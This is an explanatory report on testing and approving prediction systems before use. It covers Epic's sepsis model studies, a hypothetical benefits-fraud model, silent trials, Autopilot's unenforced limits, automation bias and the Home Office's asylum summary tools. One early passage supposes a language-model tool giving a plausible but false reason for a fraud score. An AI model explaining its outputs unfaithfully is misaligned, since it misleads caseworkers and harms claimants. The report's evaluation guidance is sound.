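**The adopter can measure whether explanations help staff catch more errors.** It gives staff a set of old cases with known answers, including some that the system got wrong, and randomly chooses who sees explanations. It then counts how many of the system's errors staff corrected and how many correct outputs they overruled. The second count is needed because an explanation that made staff distrust every output would also lead them to correct more errors. The set should include some outputs from a deliberately biased model, as in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, because a bias that affects many similar cases is more dangerous than scattered mistakes. Even with 457 clinicians, that experiment could measure the benefit of heat maps only to within about five percentage points either way, so a small office will need each person to judge many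 cases.

### Late filing at the benefits agency

Suppose the agency adds SHAP to its current model, and the chart for a flagged claimant shows that late filing contributed most to the score. The agency changes the filing date, and the score drops from 90% to 30%. It repeats this on 300 flagged claims with similar results, so the model does depend on late filing.

This is a sensible basis for a reminder, because people who file late are often still looking for a document. But lateness, like a missing document, is no reason to suspect fraud, since people also file late because they are ill or waiting for a landlord to sign something. If the agency told a claimant, "We stopped your payments because your form was 12 days late", it would be explaining the score accurately and admitting that it had no case against her.

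A less faithful explanation could be worse. If the tool ran on a language model, its explanation might cite a difference between two rent figures when the score was mainly due to late filing. The case worker would see a reason that seemed legitimate and approve the suspension. Changing the rent figure would expose the false explanation, because the score would barely move.

Training a separate fraud model on closed investigations wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. If investigators examined late claims more often, more of the recorded frauds will be late claims, and the model may learn that lateness predicts fraud. In a GAM, the agency would see a rising curve for lateness and could set it to zero. It should then check whether other facts, such as the number of reminder letters sent, stand in for lateness.

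The agency would do better to decide before training which facts could count as grounds for suspicion, such as a rent figure that contradicts the tenancy agreement or a bank account that appears on several unrelated claims. It could build a points score from such facts alone and measure how much less accurate the score is than a model that uses all the data. Staff could check each point against a document, and a claimant could answer it, for example by showing that her rent had changed since she signed the agreement.

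## Testing the system on local cases before it affects anyone

Local validation means measuring a system's performance on the adopter's own cases. The adopter first defines the outcome and the pass mark. It then tests the system on past cases, checks the timing of the inputs, measures calibration and performance in subgroups, and sets a threshold. Next, it runs the system on live cases without using the outputs, and then launches it on a small scale. The steps that take the fewest resources come first, so the adopter can drop a bad plan before it affects anyone.

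The Epic Sepsis Model shows what each step can reveal. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' medical records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. These hospitals used the model for its intended purpose, but using it with new patients in new places still caused problems.

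### Deciding what counts as a pass

Before the test, the adopter should write down what counts as a true case, who will decide, and what result the system must achieve. An adopter that waits until it has seen the results can easily talk itself into a definition that favours the system.

Epic's documentation listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of the model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their hospital and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

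Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes as labels, but hospitals and departments bill for sepsis in different ways. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

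The benefits agency similarly has to choose whether "fraud" means a suspicion in the file, an overpayment, or proof that the claimant knowingly gave false information. Many overpayments are honest mistakes, so the agency should count only cases with such proof. The investigators who decide which cases count shouldn't see the system's score, because a high score could make weak evidence look stronger.

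Given how serious the agency considers each kind of error, the system must have a positive predictive value above 90% before it is used to suspend payments, and the plan must also do more good than the investigators' current work. The agency should apply the 90% threshold to the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For example, a measured value of 92% does not pass if the true value could easily be 80%.

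### How many cases the test needs

Small tests can be very misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests, purely by chance.

A common rule of thumb, from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman's *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), is to include at least 100 true cases and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. They advise choosing an acceptable width for the confidence interval and calculating the number of cases from that.

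To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d* either way, with 95% confidence, an adopter needs roughly:

true cases = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

Suppose the agency trains a separate fraud model and expects it to catch 90% of frauds. To check this to within five percentage points, the agency needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 frauds. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, it needs about 13,900 claims to find that many. The agency receives that many claims in six weeks, but someone has to investigate all of them, which would take nearly six years at 200 a month. If the model's true sensitivity is only 70%, the same precision requires 323 frauds.

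The agency already confirms about 60 frauds a month, so it could collect 139 in about ten weeks. But most of these come from tip-offs, so the agency can't use them to measure how well the model catches unreported fraud.

Specificity needs a different calculation, because the agency wants to show that false flags are extremely rare. If the true specificity were exactly 99.9%, the chance of seeing no false flags among *n* honest claims would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So about 3,000 honest claims without a false flag would show, with 95% confidence, that specificity is above 99.9%. As a shortcut, statisticians use the rule of three: if something never happens in *n* cases, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The agency would need a specificity of 99.97% to beat its investigators, and showing that takes about 10,000 honest claims without a false flag.

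A good model can easily fail such a test. A model with a specificity of 99.95% makes half as many false flags as the agency can accept, but it would still falsely flag at least one of 3,000 honest claims 78% of the time. With 20,000 honest claims, the agency could allow up to 12 false flags and be just as sure that the model's specificity exceeds 99.9%. The same model would then pass about 79% of the time.

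This test takes much less work than the one for sensitivity, because the agency only has to check the flagged claims to count the false flags. It can estimate the number of honest claims closely enough from the total number of claims. A model that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags very few honest claims would flag about 190 claims out of 20,000, which the investigators could check in a month.

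Rejecting a bad plan takes even less testing. To show that positive predictive value is above 90%, the agency could check 29 randomly chosen flagged claims and find that all are fraudulent. If the value were 90% or lower, the chance of that result would be at most 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. The agency's present model has a positive predictive value of 8% even on its optimistic assumption, so about 27 of the 29 claimants would turn out to be honest, and the agency could drop the plan within a week.

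### When there are too few cases

The frauds a model misses are hard to count because they are among thousands of unflagged claims. Suppose the fraud model flags 90 frauds a month, and investigators find no fraud in a random sample of 500 unflagged claims. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of unflagged claims could be fraudulent. That is about 59 of the roughly 9,900 unflagged claims each month, so the model's sensitivity could be as low as 60%.

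An adopter in this position can collect cases for longer or pool them with similar organisations that use the same definition. If it pools cases, it should still look at each organisation's results separately.

An adopter may also need fewer cases if it asks a narrower question. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) proposes methods that start from an explicit statement of how uncertain the model's performance is. In an example about COVID-19 patients, deciding whether a model did more good than harm took considerably fewer cases than measuring its calibration precisely. But an adopter that already wants the system can start from an optimistic statement, so someone without a stake in the result should check it.

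If there are still too few cases, the adopter should choose a use with a lower pass mark or not use the system. The agency could test its reminder letters on a few hundred claims because missing documents are common. Fraud is too rare to test a fraud model properly, so the agency can't assume that one works.

### Testing on past cases

The adopter first tests the system on recent cases with known outcomes, using the exact version it plans to deploy. Neither the provider nor the adopter should have used those cases to train or tune the system. The test should include every case the system would have scored, because leaving out incomplete or awkward files makes the task look easier than it is.

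Results from other organisations are a poor substitute for local testing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies that tested Epic's prediction tools on more than 2.3 million patients, and pools the results for five of the tools.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
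|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Pooled figures are a poor guide to how well the sepsis model performs at any one hospital. In a network of nine hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

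A hospital that relied on the readmission score's published average would not have known how poorly it worked for one group of patients. The score's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.76 in general hospital patients, but only 0.51, about the same as guessing, in 467 patients who went home on antibiotics by drip or injection. The 95% confidence interval for that group ran from 0.45 to 0.58, so the score was weak at best for these patients.

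Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model lets each hospital tune it to local data. The point about older models is fair, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic also said that the advice to validate and customise tools locally matches its own guidance to customers, so it agrees that hospitals need to test the tools themselves.

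### What the checklists add

Two checklists help an adopter read such studies and plan its own. TRIPOD+AI lists what a report on a prediction model should contain, such as where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. Wong and colleagues followed it. An adopter can send the list to a provider and ask for whatever is missing from the provider's report.

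PROBAST+AI helps a reader judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. It updates PROBAST, which Patel and colleagues used to check each study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A study might fail the check on predictors, for example, if the model used information that staff would not have had at the time.

The checklists require judgement. Patel and colleagues had significant concerns about the study of patients on home antibiotics because it covered only that group. The study is therefore a poor basis for estimating how the readmission score performs in general, but it is the most useful one for a clinic that treats exactly those patients. Following TRIPOD+AI is also no evidence that a system works, because a complete report can describe a useless system.

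### Checking when each input became available

A past record usually contains information that nobody had when the decision was due. If the system uses that information, it will do much better in the test than in real life.

Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* describes a study that measured how much such clues mattered in about 77,000 hospital patients.

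| Scores included in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

A blood culture is a test for infection, so the last row covers the period when a warning would have been most useful. During that period, the model was barely better than chance. Similarly, only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the 2021 study both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in good time.

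To check for this problem, the adopter lists every input and finds out when it entered the database, which may be days after the event it describes. The adopter then rebuilds each past case using only the data available when the decision was made, and reruns the system. If performance falls sharply, the system was relying on later information. The adopter should repeat the test using only cases in which staff were not yet suspicious, because an alert adds little once they are.

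The benefits agency's old files may contain a corrected address, an investigator's note or a mark showing that payments are on hold. Staff add these after they suspect fraud, so new claims don't have them. If the agency has overwritten the original records, it can test the system fairly only on live claims.

### Counting people or counting scores

A system that scores the same person repeatedly can have two very different accuracy figures. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. They then judged the scores hour by hour, checking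 whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

| | Each stay counted once | Scores judged hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Many hospitals mute the alarm for several hours after an alert to spare their staff repeated alarms. In a simulation, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later, useful one.

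*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) found that the counting method also affected the measured performance of a different model, which was trained on American intensive care data. With every hourly prediction counted, the model had an AUROC of 0.84 on American patients and 0.67 on patients in Berlin. The Berlin figure fell to 0.61 when the test used only one prediction per patient, six hours before sepsis began.

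An adopter should count in the way that matches the decision. A doctor who responds to each alert needs the hourly figures, while a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watch list can reasonably count each stay once. The agency scores a claim once, when it arrives, so it needs only one figure. But if it started scoring every claimant weekly, even with a specificity of 99.9% it could flag about 5% of honest claimants in a year, assuming each week's errors are independent. If the same people kept getting flagged, fewer claimants would be affected, but they would suffer repeatedly.

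### Measuring subgroups and calibration

At the threshold Epic suggested for a first evaluation, the untuned version 2 had an overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 88% in the Boston hospitals, but the results differed greatly between age groups.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% |

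The model missed most cases in young patients and raised false alarms for about a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues found that it performed similarly across racial groups and for men and women, so a check limited to race and sex would have missed the differences by age.

If the agency divided its 139 frauds equally among five groups, it would know the sensitivity in each group only to within about 11 percentage points. False flags are easier to compare, because the agency can investigate every flagged claim and see whether, for example, self-employed people make up too many of the mistakes.

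Before checking calibration, the adopter should find out whether the score is meant to be a probability. Version 2 of Epic's model gives scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 25 doesn't mean a 25% chance of sepsis. An adopter that wants probabilities has to recalibrate the score on local cases. If it has too few cases for that, it has to test a fixed threshold instead.

### Setting a local threshold

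Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in 2022, with a new design and the option of tuning it to each hospital's records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They compared the health systems at the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
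|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Version 2 also performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. But even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

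The last row of the table also matters, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers therefore left out patients whose sepsis began in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model therefore gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

The same threshold can also miss more deaths in one group of patients than in another. At a threshold of 45, Epic's end-of-life score identified 63% of deaths among patients with advanced cancer in one study reviewed by Patel and colleagues, and 23% of deaths among older people in general in another.

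An adopter should choose its threshold on one set of local cases, based on how serious each kind of error would be in its own setting, and confirm it on another set, because a threshold chosen and tested on the same cases will look better than it is. Tuning the model takes far more data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for version 2, which a small hospital could take years to collect.

### A model that travelled well

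Sepsis Watch, a model built at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, shows that a system can sometimes work at a new site without retraining. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, even though the training data came from 2014 and 2015 and the Ohio visits from 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic.

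These figures don't establish that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because the study covered only the first 36 hours of each visit, used a different definition of sepsis, and was led by Duke's own researchers. The study does show that local tuning isn't always necessary for ranking patients well by risk.

Each department still needed its own threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the researchers set each department's threshold to give a positive predictive value of 20%. Sensitivity was 76% at the largest department and 27% at one of the smaller ones. That smaller department had the highest AUROC of the four, so an adopter that looked only at AUROC would have expected the best results there. Valan and colleagues advise setting the final threshold after a silent trial in which front-line staff check whether the flagged patients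 are worth reviewing.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the system scores live cases while the people making decisions can't see its output. The trial tests every step from data entry to score, including steps that a test on old files doesn't cover.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a silent trial rescued a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

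The team first suspected that the poor result came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more problems with the right kidney. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which it reached 0.92. Without the first trial, doctors would have received a useless warning for every child.

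The team also used the trial to find out whether the tool fitted into a clinic visit and what families thought of it. A prediction took less than a minute. An adopter can also measure the workload by counting how many flags staff would have received each day and judging whether they could have dealt with them.

Live alerts make an accuracy test harder to interpret, which is another reason to start by running the system silently. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are usually part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert could help create the outcome it predicted. Wong and colleagues couldn't run both versions of Epic's model silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

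*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and oversee AI, cites a 2026 study that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run and report them. The adopter therefore has to decide how long its trial will run, and can reasonably base this on the number of cases it needs. For the benefits agency, 20,000 claims would take two months.

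The agency also has to learn which flagged claims are fraudulent, but investigating them can delay payments or distress people. It could keep paying everyone during the investigations, and mix the flagged claims with randomly chosen ones so that investigators don't know which is which. Even if payments continue, choosing people for investigation because of their score is already a use of the score, and probably a high-risk one in the EU, so the agency has to work out its legal duties before this part of the trial.

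### Launching on a small scale

A silent trial can't show what staff will do with the output. They may ignore it, follow it blindly or spend so long on false alarms that other work suffers. A controlled launch lets an adopter measure how staff respond while it can still limit the harm.

*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) explains what different ways of launching a system can show. A pilot, in which a few staff use the system under close supervision, reveals practical problems, but it is usually too small and changes too much to measure benefit. A randomized trial can measure benefit because chance decides who is exposed to the system. The adopter should publish the trial plan in advance, including the outcome it will measure, so that it can't pick a flattering result afterward. It should also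 calculate how many cases it needs to detect a worthwhile difference.

If randomizing isn't possible, an adopter can compare results before and after the launch, but anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. Wilder and Zhou recommend at least checking the trend before the launch. If an office was already getting faster each month, it would probably have improved without the system, and the system might have slowed it down.

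*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares care before and after the launch of a children's sepsis alarm, and covers about 600,000 visits to two emergency departments. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after the launch, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The alarm also came with a new routine in which staff met to discuss the child, and that routine may have helped as much as the model did. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is useful in practice.

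The benefits agency could at first use the fraud model only to choose whom to investigate, and keep paying claimants until an investigator confirms fraud. Each month it would fill half of its 200 investigations from the model's flags and half from tip-offs, randomly assigning any claim that appears on both lists to one or the other. At present, 30% of investigations find fraud. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, the agency would need about 350 investigations of each kind, which would take three and a half months. It should also record how many honest people it investigates under each method, and how long those investigations last.

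This comparison of two ways of choosing cases wouldn't show that the score is safe for suspending payments automatically, because that use has a much stricter pass mark.

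## Approving, limiting and monitoring the new use

After the tests, the adopter can approve the new use, approve a narrower one, rebuild the system or refuse.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The system predicts what the decision requires, passes the agreed mark on local cases, and allows any reasons the adopter owes | Reminder letters |
| Approve a narrower use | It passes for some kinds of case, or for a less serious decision | Phoning claimants who may need help with a form |
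| Rebuild | The target or the data is wrong, but the adopter can get better ones | A separate score for choosing investigations |
| Refuse | The system fails, or nobody can collect enough cases to show that it passes | Suspending payments |

Whoever is accountable for the harm if the system is wrong should sign the approval. At the agency, that is the official in charge of benefit payments. A lawyer should confirm in writing that the agency can meet its legal duties.

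Before an official approves the new use, someone else should try to find fault with the plan. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and says the challengers need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A tester who reports to the manager who bought the system isn't independent, and a junior analyst may be independent but easy to ignore. If the challengers still object when the official signs, the file should include their objections.

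Sometimes there is no time to finish testing. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting its use, watching it more closely and telling the people concerned about its limitations. This is reasonable for a bank risking its own money but riskier for a public body, as when American officials started using the PATTERN score to choose prisoners for release within days of the pandemic order. An emergency approval should therefore have an end date, after which the system stops unless someone renews the approval.

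### Writing down permitted and excluded uses

An approval should cover one use, described by the same six answers the adopter gave when it compared the tasks. It should also list the uses that colleagues are most likely to ask for next, and exclude them by name. For the agency's reminder model, the record might read:

| | Reminder model |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Choosing whom to write to or phone about a missing document |
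| Excluded | Stopping, reducing or delaying payments; choosing whom to investigate; sharing scores with other agencies |
| New assessment needed if | The agency adds a group of claimants or a data field, installs a new version, moves the cut-off, or gives the score more weight in a decision |

The last trigger is the hardest to notice because it can happen without any change to the software or the rules. The agency can watch for it by recording how often staff act against the score. If they used to disagree with it in 20% of cases and now do so in 1%, the score determines the decision in practice, even if the procedure manual leaves that decision to staff.

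Software can enforce some of these rules. The agency can block the fraud team's access to the scores and log every request for a score. It should also label the field "chance of a missing document", since people are more likely to reuse a column called "risk score" for other purposes.

A written list works less well for a general-purpose assistant that can plan and use other software. CERRE points out that such an assistant could start doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. An adopter then has to limit which databases the assistant can open and which actions it can take.

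### Limits built into the system

An input check can reject a case before the system scores it, for example because a required field is blank, a date is in the future or the file type is unexpected. In the Toronto hospital's silent trial, the kidney model failed mainly because the images were in a different file format. A one-line check of the format would have stopped every image.

The system can also abstain, giving no score and passing the case to a person. Suppose it correctly scores 95% of 8,000 familiar claims and 70% of 2,000 unfamiliar ones, or 90% overall. If it abstains on the unfamiliar claims, 95% of its scores are correct, and staff handle the other 2,000 claims.

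A probability near 50% is one reason to abstain, but abstaining only then would miss cases unlike any in the training data, for which a model can still give a probability near 0% or 100%. The check for empty regions in the training data can find such cases. The adopter can then test several cut-offs for abstaining on local cases and compare the errors each one avoids with the extra work it creates.

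Abstaining disadvantages the people concerned. If most of the 2,000 claims come from self-employed people, self-employed claimants may all wait longer for their money. The agency should therefore measure waiting times as well as errors, and provide enough staff to handle the cases sent back to them.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as road types, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. Tesla stated such conditions for Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, but didn't enforce them. Its manuals said the steering feature was for attentive drivers on controlled-access highways, where no traffic crosses, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

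In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes, recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention. After a very similar fatal crash in Florida in March 2019, the Board repeated its recommendations.

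In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more warnings and driver checks, but still didn't confine the steering feature to controlled-access highways. In April 2024, the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

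*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one. In August 2025 a jury returned a verdict of $243 million against Tesla, and in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it.

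Tesla has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible and argues that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis. The U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that a business coalition has asked the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out non-standard features.

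Tesla's defence has some force, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he knew he was supposed to watch the road. But Tesla had also encouraged drivers to trust the system. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes a 2016 advertisement about the person in the driver's seat: "He's not doing anything. The car is driving itself." It was also technically feasible to limit where Autopilot worked, because General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways.

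A benefits agency can enforce such limits far more easily than a carmaker. If the approval covers only claims from people already receiving benefits, the agency can block the software from scoring any others. A clerk can take over those claims the next morning, while a driver may have two seconds to take control of a car.

### Human review as a safeguard

Adopters that can't make a system accurate enough often promise that a person will check its output. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but whether that oversight works depends on what the reviewers do.

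Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the system didn't flag (errors of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

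Experts also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right answers more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The AI was right in many of the 560 assessments, so the chance that wrong advice misleads an expert must be higher than 7%.

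*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public on an identification task. People switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of cases in one sample and 9.0% in the other. The experiment could detect only errors of commission.

These rates are far too high for the agency. Under its optimistic assumption, the model flags 90 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones each month. If reviewers confirmed every fraud but also wrongly approved 7% of the false flags, the agency would suspend 90 fraudsters and 69 honest people. That is a positive predictive value of 57%, and the agency needs more than 90%. To exceed 90%, reviewers would have to wrongly approve fewer than ten of the 990 false flags, or about 1%, and no experiment here suggests that they could.

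So many false alarms can also have the opposite effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which false alarms often led people to stop using an automated aid. Reviewers who find that 11 of every 12 flags are wrong may start clearing all of them without looking, including the ones that caught real fraud.

According to the same summary, people rely on AI advice less blindly if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. At the agency, a reviewer could first read the claim without the score and write down their view, then see the flag next to the two documents that conflict on the rent.

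Reviewers need enough time to do this. If each check takes half an hour, 1,080 flags a month take 540 hours, or about four full-time staff. Reviewers also need the original records, because they can't tell what a summary or score leaves out if that is all they see. They need the authority to clear a claimant without asking a manager, and some protection when a reasonable decision turns out badly. Otherwise following the score will be safer for the reviewer, as it seems to have been for the bail judges in Albright's study.

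The agency can test its reviewers by adding invented cases with wrong flags to the queue and counting how many they catch. Because the cases are invented, nobody loses money if a reviewer misses one. Some of the wrong flags should follow a plausible pattern, like the errors of the biased model that misled clinicians.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, relies on human review for two narrow tools built on a general-purpose language model. One summarises transcripts of interviews in which asylum seekers explain why they fled. The other finds and summarises official information about conditions in their home countries. The transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and the ministry wanted to speed up decisions.

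The Home Office tested both tools between May and December 2024, as described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
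| Users not fully confident in the summaries, or not confident in the search tool's accuracy | 23% | 5% |

The quality of decisions was similar with and without the tools. But in the pilot, specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The result therefore doesn't show how good decisions would be if caseworkers received those summaries too.

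Other parts of the evidence were weak. The 23% in the table is about six of the 26 people who replied to a survey. The caseworkers reported their own times, and the offices that took part weren't chosen to represent the rest. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers left out references to keep the pilot simple. The Home Office recognised most of these limits and recommended fixing the tools' known faults before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely at first, and doing a full evaluation afterwards.

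All asylum caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Asylum seekers don't learn that AI summarised their case. In October 2026, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a six-month investigation drawing on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July, that nobody was checking the quality of the search tool's text, and that the government planned no independent audit.

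The experts checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed the first assessment, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They assessed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again, which is 15% of all 203. If the experts chose the summaries at random, the true rate of second failures was probably between 10% and 20%. The comparison with the pilot's 9% is only rough, because the experts may not have applied the same standard.

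*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a summary fails the standard if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Experts also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score for that can't make it fail. This is a gap in the standard because a caseworker is unlikely to notice that a summary never mentions a detention or a threat. The asylum seeker would notice at once, but never sees the summary and can correct only the interview record.

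### The government's reply

The Home Office's main answer, given to WIRED by a spokesperson, is that trained caseworkers decide every claim and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The ministry also says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

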